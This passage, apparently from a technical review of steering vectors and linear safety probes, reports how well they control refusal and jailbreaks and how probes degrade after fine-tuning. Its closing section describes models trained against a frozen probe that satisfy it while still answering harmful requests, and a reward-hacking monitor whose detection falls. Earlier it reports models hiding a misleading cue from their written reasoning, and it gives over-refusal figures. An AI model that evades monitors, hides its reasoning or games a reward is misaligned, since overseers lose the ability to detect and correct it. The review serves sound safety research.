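Across nine models, the edit increased refusal of harmful requests most in the models that had refused least. Yi-6B refused 81.3% of harmful requests before the edit and 99.5% after it, while its compliance with harmless requests fell from 99.6% to 97.7%. Compliance fell further in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, from 98.6% to 91.4%, while its refusal of harmful requests rose from 90.4% to 99.3%. The edit also gave some protection against jailbreaks. On WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests,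 the attack success rate against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 90.7% to 36.7%.

Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, changed by at most 0.6 points. The harmless requests were ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, so these results give little evidence about harmless questions that sound dangerous.

### Why a good detector can be a poor control

Walsh and Barkett's vector failed to control the size of a model's bets. They suggest one possible reason is that a model can represent something without using it to choose its answer.

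A second reason is that a probe's coefficients also compensate for irrelevant variation. In the earlier example with four prompts, logistic regression separated the two groups with the direction (2, −1), whereas the difference of means, (2, 0), did not. The difference of means makes more sense for steering, because adding it to the average harmless activation, (1, 2), gives exactly the harmful average, (3, 2). Adding (2, −1) instead gives (3, 1), lowering the second number even though its average is the same in both groups.

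Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied the range between these two directions with the formula

$$w_\gamma \propto (\Sigma_W + \gamma I)^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference of means, $\Sigma_W$ describes how the numbers vary together within each group, and $I$ is the identity matrix. In the four-prompt example, the formula gives a direction proportional to $(4 + \gamma, -2)$. With $\gamma$ close to 0 this is the logistic probe's direction, and with a very large $\gamma$ it is almost the difference of means.

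They tested many values of $\gamma$ on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using truthfulness and sentiment as the properties to detect and control. Because a longer push would have a bigger effect, they compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on neutral Wikipedia sentences equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and property, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for detection was. For sentiment, a direction between the two extremes steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference of means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for detection and steering matched.

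Steering with the difference of means can still fail badly. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-2-2B about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A linear probe separated these questions from questions about real things with an AUROC of 1.000, but adding the difference of means to the activations caused the model to make up more answers.

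A likely reason is that the two groups differed in the kind of question, not the kind of answer. The unsteered model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things, so the average for that group mostly reflected fabrication. In the data Arditi and colleagues used, the harmful prompts were also the ones the models refused, so a single subtraction captured the differences in both prompt and response.

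Galeone and colleagues found a more effective direction by starting from the model's output weights for words that typically begin a refusal. This direction was about 83 degrees from one of their detection directions. When they steered with the detection direction rotated 15 degrees towards it, the model declined 73% of questions with obviously invented names and 60% of those with plausible invented ones, but only about 2% of questions about real things.

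For a simpler behaviour, wrapping output in code-formatting marks, a single direction detected whether the model would do it, and adding that direction removed the marks every time. Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between separately built detection and control directions did not predict which behaviours a builder can steer, though they had hoped it would.

### Effects that vary and sometimes reverse

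A vector that works on average can have the opposite of the intended effect on many prompts. Suppose it raises the score for the desired answer by 3 on each of six prompts and lowers it by 2 on each of four others. The average change is (18 − 8) / 10 = +1, so the vector appears to work.

Tan and colleagues looked for this pattern in 40 multiple-choice datasets. They measured how much the model preferred the desired answer at each of seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. The slope of the line through these measurements shows how well the steering works, and a negative slope means that the vector reduces the model's preference for the desired answer. On several datasets, almost half of the prompts had a negative slope.

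Part of the variation came from whether the desired answer was option A or option B. The vector worked much better with A on some datasets and with B on others. Tan and colleagues had balanced the two positions in the data used to build the vectors, so balancing alone doesn't remove this bias.

They also added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Most vectors still worked, though usually less well, and some depended heavily on the original prompt. Vectors carried over better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the original and changed prompts. This is a problem for safety uses, because people usually want steering to produce behaviour the model does not already show.

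Braun used 36 of these datasets to examine why some traits are easier to steer than others. Steering had larger effects and fewer reversals for traits whose individual differences $\Delta_i$ agreed closely with their average, as measured by cosine similarity. If two questions give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), the average is (3, 0), and each has a similarity of 0.95 with it. If they give (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the similarity is only 0.32, so the steering vector points well away from both differences. Effects were also larger and reversals fewer for traits where the activations for the two answers separated cleanly along the steering vector.

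A builder can calculate both measures before steering anything, because both require only the activations used to build the vector. Collecting more examples may not improve a poor vector, because in most datasets vectors built from 150 examples already had a similarity above 0.95 with those built from 500. Braun favours the explanation that some traits don't correspond to any single direction. The evidence is correlations in one fairly old model that answered multiple-choice questions, so the measures need testing on newer models and on free text.

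The effect of steering also depends on how consistently the model gives the same answer. Sadeghi and Becker steered their three models towards saying they did not know the answers to trivia questions. Abstentions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points where a model's wrong answers varied between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points where it repeated the same wrong answer.

### Different vectors with similar effects

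Even when a vector works reliably, its success does not prove that it points in the direction the model itself uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, show why. For a small push of strength $\alpha$, the change in the model's output scores $o$ is approximately linear:

$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v$$

The matrix $J$ measures how strongly each output score responds to each number in the activation. If some vector $v_0$ satisfies $J v_0 = 0$, then $J(v + v_0) = Jv$, and steering with $v + v_0$ has the same effect as steering with $v$. For instance, if the second number in a two-number activation had no effect on the later layers, the vectors (2, 0) and (2, 5) would steer equally well, although they are 68 degrees apart.

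Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits, including politeness and truthfulness. They added random vectors at right angles to each steering vector and used Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, to compare the resulting text. Values below 0.2 conventionally count as negligible, and the average was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

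They also built each vector by a second method, using the direction along which the activations vary most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.54), yet $d$ was only 0.19.

The mathematical argument is sound for small pushes, but the experiments are less conclusive. The reported values of $d$ compare the steering vectors with each other, not with an unsteered model. Two vectors that both do very little would also get a low score, which might explain the sentiment result. The matrix $J$ also changes from prompt to prompt, so two vectors that behave identically on one set of prompts may behave differently on another. However, Venkatesh and Kurapath found similar results across several kinds of prompt. Braun also found that seven ways of writing the training prompts gave vectors that differed in direction but performed about equally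 well.

If many vectors can have the same effect, how someone builds a vector may matter less than where they use it. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one of the wrong answers. Models often choose that answer without mentioning the cue in their written reasoning, which makes the reasoning less useful to anyone monitoring it. The vectors were meant to make the models mention the cue.

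Steering worked reliably only on Gemma-3-12B, the largest of the three models. The share of its answers that mentioned the professor rose by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on BBH (a set of hard reasoning tasks) and 6 on GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions). On MMLU, four ways of building the vector all gave gains of 24 to 28 points. Among the MMLU answers that followed the cue, steering also reduced the share that didn't mention it from 31% to 5%.

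Nguyen and colleagues then applied each vector to cues and datasets it was not built on. The size of the effect correlated strongly with how well the new setting's own vector worked there (0.87 across cues and 0.97 across datasets), but only weakly with how well the transferred vector had worked in its original setting (0.11 and 0.22).

The two high correlations are partly an artefact of measuring both effects on the same questions. When the effects were measured on separate halves of the questions, the correlations fell to 0.41 and 0.75, although halving the sample also adds noise. The steering layer also differed between settings, so some of the apparent influence of the setting may come from the layer. Even so, a vector's good results in the setting where it was built are a poor guide to its effect elsewhere, so an operator has to test it in the setting where it will be used.

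### An English refusal direction in other languages

Language is a practical example of such a change in setting. Models that refuse harmful requests in English often answer the same requests in languages with little training data. Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, tried to fix this for Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa using only English data. The method computes a refusal direction $\hat{v}$ of length 1 from 100 harmful and 50 harmless English prompts, then raises every activation to a minimum level along it:

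$$h' = h + \max(0,\; \alpha - h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

With $\alpha = 6$, an activation that extends 2 units in the refusal direction gets a push of 4, and one that already extends 7 units gets none. Unlike conditional steering, this method doesn't need a detector to trigger it. Activations from harmless prompts usually extend least in the refusal direction, so they tend to get the largest push.

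On Llama-3.1-70B, the share of harmful requests refused rose by 96 to 100 percentage points in the four languages. Results on the smaller models were mixed. On Mistral-7B, the share rose by 75 points in Igala and 25 in Yoruba, and the model refused 6% and 8% of harmless prompts in those languages, respectively. On Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest setting raised the share by 49 points in Igala, where the model refused 6% of harmless prompts. The same setting produced a similar gain in Hausa, but there the model refused half of the harmless prompts. Llama-3-8B refused all or nearly all harmless prompts in every language.

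Some of the gains may not come from real refusals. When Faruna read 128 of the outputs, most of those from the smaller models were statements that the model didn't understand the language. For the 70B model, 92% of the flagged refusals in Yoruba and 84% in Igala were judged genuine.

The evidence about side effects is also limited. Faruna did not measure refusals of harmless prompts on the 70B model, where the steering changed the output probabilities by more than the paper's limit. The abstract puts the loss on MMLU below 0.35 points, but the full results include a drop of 0.98 for Mistral. The MMLU tests also used weaker steering than the best refusal results needed, with a strength of 2 instead of 25 for Mistral and at most 40 instead of 70 for Qwen.

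In Arabic, the method reduced refusals instead of increasing them. They fell by 20 points on Llama-3.1-70B and by 10 on Qwen2.5-7B, which had refused only 11% of the harmful requests before steering. Faruna attributes this to a mismatch between the English and Arabic representations and advises against using an English direction for Arabic at all.

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) also found large differences between languages. Adding an English refusal vector to Qwen2.5-14B reduced the share of harmful requests it answered from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Harmful and harmless prompts were also much harder to tell apart in the model's activations for Bashkir and Tajik than for Belarusian. The English vector therefore worked best in the language where the model already refused most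 harmful requests, and less well in the two where it was needed most.

A little data from the target languages may help. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) describes a method that combines data from well-resourced languages with a few low-resource examples. Averaged over six low-resource languages, the method raised the refusal rate from 43.9% to 67.2% for harmful requests, but only from 9.9% to 12.7% for harmless ones.

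### Eight training-free methods on four models

Si and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of steering with its alternatives, re-testing eight training-free methods on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Four of the methods change the prompt, for example by adding the safety instructions that Meta wrote for Llama 2. Two change the activations, and two change how the model chooses each word.

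One of the two activation methods is ordinary steering, which Si and colleagues tried with a refusal vector and a sycophancy vector. The other, spectral editing, strengthens the parts of an activation associated with good examples and suppresses those associated with bad ones. It has separate versions for truthfulness and social bias. ROSE, one of the word-choice methods, penalizes words that the model would favour after a prompt asking for bad behaviour.

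The table shows the percentage of harmful requests in HarmBench that each model refused.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 98.5 | 90.5 | 88.0 |
| Safety instructions | 90.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Refusal vector | 75.0 | 98.5 | 85.5 | 84.0 |
| Sycophancy vector | 79.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 97.5 |
| Spectral editing, truthfulness | 67.0 | 98.5 | 90.5 | 0.0 |
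| Spectral editing, bias | 51.0 | 84.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| ROSE | 82.5 | 99.0 | 83.0 | 70.0 |

The refusal vector increased refusals on Mistral, made no difference on Llama-2, and slightly reduced refusals on both Llama-3.1 models. The plain safety instructions beat it on all four. The sycophancy vector looks better in this table, but it ruined many answers, as the other results for Mistral-7B show:

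| Method on Mistral-7B | Truthfulness (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | MMLU (%) | Answer quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7 | 9 | 55.6 | 8.2 |
| Safety instructions | 50.4 | 23 | 52.1 | 7.8 |
| Refusal vector | 45.0 | 19 | 55.6 | 5.6 |
| Sycophancy vector | 47.6 | 18 | 55.6 | 1.7 |
| Spectral editing, truthfulness | 48.3 | 7 | 55.7 | 7.9 |
| ROSE | 56.1 | 12 | 52.4 | 7.2 |

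Truthfulness is accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The harmless requests are XSTest prompts that sound dangerous but are not. Another language model graded answer quality.

The refusal vector was more useful against jailbreaks. On Mistral, it reduced the success rate of one automated attack from 78% to 39% and that of another from 76% to 10.5%. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, the first attack's success rate fell only from 58% to 49.5%, and the second's rose from 71% to 77%.

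On three of the four models, both steering vectors left the MMLU score unchanged to three decimal places, even where the quality of the written answers collapsed. A stable MMLU score is therefore weak evidence that steering is harmless, including in the studies by Faruna and by Abu Shairah and colleagues. Spectral editing for truthfulness had an even more extreme result on the 70B model, where answer quality fell from 8.95 to 1.0 while truthfulness stayed at 41% and MMLU dropped by only two points. The zero refusals in the first table probably reflect broken text, because Si and colleagues counted refusals by searching for typical phrases.

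The re-test by Si and colleagues may understate how well steering can work, because they mostly used settings from earlier papers and did not tune them for each model. Abu Shairah and colleagues did choose the best layer for each model, and their edit slightly increased refusals on Llama-3.1-8B, where the refusal vector had reduced them. The re-test therefore shows that settings transfer poorly between models, but it does not measure how well a carefully tuned vector could do.

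Si and colleagues also tried eight combinations of three methods on Llama-2-7B, with one method changing the prompt, one the activations and one the word choice. None improved safety, truthfulness and bias together. The combination they rate best overall uses safety instructions, spectral editing for truthfulness and DoLa, which compares the predictions of later and earlier layers. It raised refusals of harmful requests from 98.5% to 100% and truthfulness from 31.5% to 33.7%, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests from 40% to 83%.

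When ROSE replaced DoLa, the model still refused 37% of harmless requests. Truthfulness rose to 36.2%, but answer quality fell from 7.0 to 5.9 out of 10. With each of the four combinations that included spectral editing for bias, the model refused fewer harmful requests than it did unmodified, and its answer quality was below 2.

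## Fine-tuning and compression: does an old probe still work?

An operator may notice when an update breaks a steering vector, because the model's answers change. A broken probe doesn't change the answers, so the operator can only find out whether its scores are still accurate by testing it on labelled examples.

In Duan's large-scale tests, quantization rarely damaged the old probes, but fine-tuning often did, and the damage varied greatly with the property the probe detected.

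### Two models, four properties and twelve updates

Duan used two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and fitted linear probes for four properties:

- Harmfulness, using prompts labelled harmful or harmless from a public dataset called WildGuardMix.
- Private data, meaning whether a text contains concrete personal details.
- Refusal, using XSTest. Despite the name, this probe distinguishes unsafe prompts from safe ones that sound similar, and does not check whether the model refuses them.
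- High stakes, using synthetic prompts that a template turns into matched low-stakes and high-stakes versions.

Each property had up to 1,000 examples, with 30% kept for testing. The probes were logistic regressions on the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. Duan fitted them at six layers, from the 4th to the 24th. Each layer had five probes, each trained on a different random 85% of the training examples.

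Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization. Two convert the model to 8 or 4 bits as it loads, two compress only the weights by more elaborate methods, and one compresses the activations as well. Another six came from three LoRA adapters, trained on general instructions, on safe refusals, or on rewriting text to remove personal details. Duan tested each adapter both as a separate addition and merged into the weights. The last update was a QLoRA adapter trained on safety data.

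A cell is one combination of model, property, update, layer and probe. The full grid has 2 × 4 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 cells, but three of the quantized versions did not exist for Gemma, which left 2,520. In each cell, Duan compared the probe's AUROC on the same test prompts before and after the update. Every probe started at 0.75 or higher. Duan counted a fall of 0.05 or more as a big drop and a final AUROC below 0.70 as a failure.

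| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization on loading | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

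The gap between quantization and fine-tuning holds wherever Duan sets the cut-off for a big drop between 0.03 and 0.07. Across that range, fewer than 7% of the quantization cells had a big drop, compared with more than 35% for each kind of fine-tuning. Merging an adapter made almost no difference, and the same cells failed whether or not it was merged. The damage therefore comes from the change in the weights, not from how the operator serves the adapter.

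The 1,680 fine-tuning cells provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they come from only eight trained adapters, four for each model, and the five probes at a layer share most of their training data. The published confidence intervals, such as 40% to 47% for LoRA, treat the cells as independent, so they are too narrow to predict the effect of a new adapter. Duan did train the safety adapter from three random seeds, and the median changes in AUROC differed by at most 0.024.

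The table's comparison between LoRA and QLoRA, which has the worst result, isn't quite fair. The QLoRA adapter was trained only on safety data, whereas the LoRA rows average over three kinds of data. When Bakker and Louizos trained both kinds of adapter on the same refusal examples, QLoRA did about as much damage as LoRA on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. On the 7-billion-parameter version, it did less damage with 256 training examples and slightly more with 512.

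### Private data and refusal at opposite extremes

The next table groups the same cells by property, with recall measured at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Property | Median AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall (points) | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
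| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 | 7.9% | 0% |

A third of the cells behind each row are quantization cells, which hardly ever had a big drop. The rate of big drops after fine-tuning alone must therefore have been between 82% and 86% for private data and between 8% and 12% for refusal. A private-data probe like this one will probably get noticeably worse when an operator fine-tunes the model.

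Duan suggests two reasons why the private-data probes are fragile. Concrete personal details may occupy minor directions in activation space that fine-tuning easily disturbs, and some of the adapters retrained the model on this kind of text. The second reason can explain only part of the damage, because in a later experiment with three of the updates, the private-data probes lost between 0.13 and 0.15 under each one, including those trained on safety data. Training on a topic also doesn't always spoil the probe for it, since the safety adapters left the refusal probes comparatively stable.

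Private data is also visible in the text, and Kirch and colleagues found that probes for visible properties tend to work well on new inputs. However, they tested an unchanged model, and a probe that handles unfamiliar text can still depend on details of the weights that an update will alter.

A small drop in AUROC can matter, as the recall column shows. The harmfulness probes lost a median of only 0.024 in AUROC but 10 percentage points in recall. The individual recall figures are rough, because with about 150 harmless test prompts, a 1% false positive rate allows only one false alarm. The private-data probes lost less recall, probably because their recall was already low. If scores follow bell curves, a probe with an AUROC of 0.85 catches only about 19% of positive examples at a 1% false positive rate.

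Bakker and Louizos partly replicated these results with XSTest and two Qwen2.5 models. On the 7-billion-parameter model, quantization cost ordinary probes 0.2 to 0.3 AUROC points (hundredths), and on the 3-billion-parameter model 2.3 to 3.6 points, mostly because of a single layer. Fine-tuning on 256 or 512 refusal examples cost 4.8 to 9.8 points. (Their own design, which describes a prompt by its distances from a fixed set of examples, lost at most 4.2.)

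Fine-tuning was again a greater risk to the probes than compression. But the refusal probe was much less stable than in Duan's experiments, even though the prompts came from the same dataset and one of the two models was the same. The different fine-tuning data may explain this gap. The ranking of the four properties is therefore not a fixed list of safe and unsafe probes.

### A signal that moves

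A probe could lose accuracy because the updated model no longer represents the property, or because the model now represents it along a different direction. Duan's results mostly fit the second explanation, since refitted probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost accuracy.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that the probe's scores for harmful and harmless prompts follow two bell curves of equal width. Let $d$ be the distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, gives the standard formula for this case:

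$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. With a separation of 2.5, the AUROC is $\Phi(1.77) = 0.96$.

Now suppose each activation has two numbers, both with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Harmless prompts centre on (0, 0) and harmful prompts on (2.5, 0), and the probe reads only the first number. If fine-tuning rotates the axis between the two groups by 60 degrees, the harmful prompts centre on (1.25, 2.17). They are still 2.5 away from the harmless ones, so a refitted probe has the same AUROC as before, 0.96. But the separation along the first number is only 1.25, so the old probe's AUROC falls to $\Phi(0.88) = 0.81$.

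In general, the old probe keeps a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation after a turn of $\theta$ degrees, so small turns do little harm. In this example, a 30-degree turn would reduce the AUROC only from 0.96 to 0.94, and a big drop would require a turn of about 40 degrees.

As the scores of harmful and harmless prompts move closer together, recall at a 1% false positive rate falls much faster than AUROC. That rate requires a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless mean. When the harmful mean is 2.5 standard deviations above the harmless mean, about 57% of harmful prompts score above the threshold, but only 14% do when the gap halves to 1.25.

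### A shift that AUROC cannot reveal

Fine-tuning may also raise every score by the same amount, for example by shifting all the model's activations slightly in the probe's direction. As in the earlier example where every score rose by 2, this leaves the AUROC unchanged but pushes additional harmless prompts above the operator's fixed threshold.

The next table returns to the two bell curves, with the threshold that originally gave a false positive rate of 1%.

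| Change to the model | AUROC of old probe | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 57% | 1% |
| Axis turns by 60 degrees | 0.81 | 14% | 1% |
| All scores rise by one standard deviation | 0.96 | 88% | 9% |
| All scores fall by one standard deviation | 0.96 | 20% | 0.04% |

Over a million harmless requests, the upward shift raises the number of false alarms from 10,000 to about 92,000, which somebody will notice. The downward shift is more dangerous because false alarms almost disappear while the probe misses four in five harmful prompts. Duan's tables report recall at a fixed false positive rate, which ordinarily involves setting a new threshold for each model, so they can't reveal this kind of failure either.

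Tsatsos found a similar effect in real models. Probes fitted on four base models wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. On reasoning models derived from those base models, the same probes with the same threshold flagged 38% to 68%. Yet their AUROC for separating these prompts from harmful ones changed by no more than 0.042 in any of the four families, and it improved in two.

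### Larger updates than LoRA

Duan's adapters were small additions to small models, whereas Tsatsos tested probes after much heavier training, on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek had turned each of the four base models into a reasoning model by distillation, training it on about 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger model. Each base model also had an official chat version. Tsatsos fitted a logistic probe on XSTest prompts in each base model and applied it unchanged to the reasoning and chat versions, always testing on types of prompt that were not used to fit the probe.

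| Base model | AUROC on base model | Change after distillation | Change in chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | +0.006 |

None of these changes comes close to causing a large drop in the old probe's performance. The direction between the average safe and the average unsafe prompt turned by 17 to 35 degrees, which should do only moderate damage according to the cosine rule. After distillation, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a new probe could find, more than the 82% to 86% that the rule predicts from the angles. Tsatsos suggests that part of the turn is along directions that the probe does not read.

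Tsatsos built 38 directions unrelated to safety, for instance by comparing prompts that start with "How" with those that don't, and they turned by similar amounts. Distillation seems to rearrange the activations generally, without any special effect on safety. The size of the turn was also a poor guide to how much accuracy a probe lost, so measuring the angle between the old and new directions can't replace testing the probe.

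Surprisingly, 800,000 training examples harmed the probes less than the few hundred that Bakker and Louizos used. Both tests drew on XSTest, so the property being probed can't explain the difference. The position where the probe reads the model's activations may matter. Tsatsos averaged the activations of the last eight tokens of a plain prompt. Duan used only the last token of a prompt in chat format, immediately before the answer, where training a model to refuse might change the activations most. In a small check of 12 cells, Duan found that probes on the model's response lost 0.082 in AUROC, compared with 0.030 for probes on the prompt. But the models and training data also differed, and no experiment separates these possible causes.

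The results from Tsatsos show that more training does not always make a probe worse. They cover only one property, two families of base model and one distillation recipe, so they don't establish that other probes still work after heavy fine-tuning.

### Repairing a probe without labels

If the signal has only moved, an operator may be able to translate the new activations back into the old coordinates. Duan's repair runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and the updated model, which gives a pair of activations $x_i$ and $x'_i$ for each prompt. It then finds a matrix $A$ that turns the new activation into something close to the old one. A common way to do this is to minimize the total squared error:

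$$\sum_i \lVert A x'_i - x_i \rVert^2$$

The old probe then takes $A x'$ as input instead of $x'$. For a linear probe with coefficients $w$, this adds no computation while the model is running, because $w \cdot (A x') = (A^\top w) \cdot x'$. The operator can calculate the new coefficients $A^\top w$ once and discard the matrix.

Suppose each activation has two numbers and the old probe's score is the first, so a harmful prompt with activation (2, 1) scores 2. Fine-tuning then rotates every activation by 90 degrees, which changes this one to (−1, 2) and lowers its score to −1. The rotation can be found from the paired activations without labeling any prompts as harmful. Applying the matrix that reverses it changes the probe's coefficients from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which brings the score back to 2.

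Duan tried this on 216 cells across all four properties and three fine-tuning updates. The probe needed no repair in 105 cells, and the repair worked in all of the other 111. For each model, update and layer, a single map worked for all four properties. The probes got much worse when Duan shuffled the pairs or used a random rotation, so the improvement depends on matching each prompt with itself.

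The 100% success rate partly reflects a generous standard, which counted a repair if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought the probe above 0.70. The recoveries were much better than that. Private-data probes returned to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update, and harmfulness probes to 0.954–0.958, compared with 0.951. In principle, the map should also return the scores to their old scale, but AUROC doesn't measure scale, so the operator still has to check the threshold.

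The repair also requires the old model, or at least its stored activations for a suitable set of prompts. Anyone who plans to update a model should save those activations before deleting the old model.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) provides independent support, though from tiny models trained on made-up stories. Probes that worked at one stage of training fell almost to chance within 1,500 more steps. A map fitted on about 7,000 unlabelled pairs restored them fully, and it also worked between models trained separately from different random starts, succeeding in all nine attempts. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the loss. The rest required stretching some directions more than others, so the 60-degree turn in the earlier example is a simplification.

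### When the signal really disappears

No map can restore information that the updated model no longer represents. Dingeto caused this loss deliberately by training a model to make its activations easier to reconstruct from a short text description. Details missing from the description disappeared from the activations, and even newly fitted probes could not detect them.

A signal can also fade under ordinary training. Dingeto trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, with an extra objective that made the presence of 64 chosen words easy to read from its activations. New probes then detected these words with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. After 2,000 steps of training without the extra objective, new probes reached only 0.79 to 0.81, little better than on a model never trained with it. Most of the signal had gone after the first 250 steps, apparently because the model did not otherwise use such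 a clear signal.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of showing it examples to imitate, may fall between the two cases. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model while its developers trained it to write code. Their probe read which of several tasks in the prompt was paired with a given name. The old probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during training, and a refitted probe reached 0.792.

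Refitting recovered only about half of the loss, far less than in Duan's experiments. The property has little to do with safety. The model also became worse at the task itself, so some of the information may really have been lost. Tsatsos found that activations had barely changed in other models trained by reinforcement learning. The old probes worked almost perfectly on those models, but this doesn't show whether they would still work after larger changes.

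A refitted linear probe can fail even when the information is still in the model. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, show this with an image model that classifies birds. During training, they used a method that removes the linear signal for the background (land or water) from one layer. At that layer, the old probe had an AUROC of 0.44 and a refitted linear probe had 0.59, but a nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98. Linear probes worked again two layers later.

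The removal method gives both backgrounds the same average activation, but the activations can still spread differently around that average. Suppose harmful prompts produce the values −2 and 2, while harmless ones produce −0.5 and 0.5. Both averages are 0, and no single threshold separates the groups. A probe that squares the values first can separate them, because it gets 4 for the harmful prompts and 0.25 for the harmless ones. Later layers of the model can do a similar calculation.

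### Choosing which probes to test first

An operator with many probes may not have time to re-test all of them after every update. Duan therefore trained statistical models to predict how much AUROC each probe would lose, using only information available before testing the updated model. The inputs include the type of update, the property, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and the distance between the two groups' average activations.

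A simple lookup table can also make such predictions, for instance by using the average amount that similar probes lost. Duan compared the best learned predictor with the best of eight such tables by rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect predicted order and 0 for one no better than chance. In each test, the predictor had no data about one part of the grid.

| What the predictor had not seen | Best lookup table | Best learned predictor |
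|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| One whole family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 |
| One property | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 |

The learned predictor was clearly more useful for new kinds of update, but it added little for a new model. The study included only two models, so the predictor had only one to learn from. In one comparison, an operator who could re-test only 30% of the probes would have found up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops by following the predictor's ranking.

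The predictor reached a correlation of 0.669 using only the type of model, property, update and layer. Adding all the measurements of the probe and its activations raised this only to 0.703. The average error was about 0.024, half the size of a big drop, so operators can use the predictor to decide which probes to test first, but not to certify that a probe still works. It also needs records of how earlier probes fared, which a new operator won't have.

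Duan recommends re-testing probes after every fine-tuning, trying the label-free repair on any that have worsened, and collecting new labels only if the repair fails. After quantization, spot checks may be enough. The evidence comes from two models with at most 7 billion parameters, LoRA-type updates, and four properties, one of which was synthetic. Excluding the synthetic property sharpens the contrast, with big drops in 2.5% of quantization cells and 48% to 59% of fine-tuning cells.

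### When the probe shapes the training

In all these cases, the update did not use the probe. Some developers instead use a probe's score as a training signal, for example by penalizing a model whenever the probe detects deception. This training directly pushes the score down, and it can do so without removing the behaviour.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes this failure. Models trained against a frozen probe learned to satisfy it completely while still complying with many harmful requests. Harmful answers became much rarer when the researchers kept refitting the probe during training, and a similar procedure made another model more honest. After training, newly fitted linear probes detected harmfulness about as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90.

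The models' behaviour did improve, but they hardly ever refused outright, and many of their answers to harmful requests were garbled or changed the subject. The probe could penalize a harmful answer, but it contained no information about what a good answer would look like.

An old probe can deteriorate even if the model never misbehaves. *Reward hacking* means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, such as passing a test without solving the problem. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports a training run in which a probe monitored for reward hacking and none occurred. At first the probe wrongly flagged about 60% of the answers. Over 400 steps its scores drifted down until it flagged almost none. This reduced false alarms, but the probe also got worse at detecting real reward hacking. On examples from other runs, it detected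 48% of cases, down from 89%.

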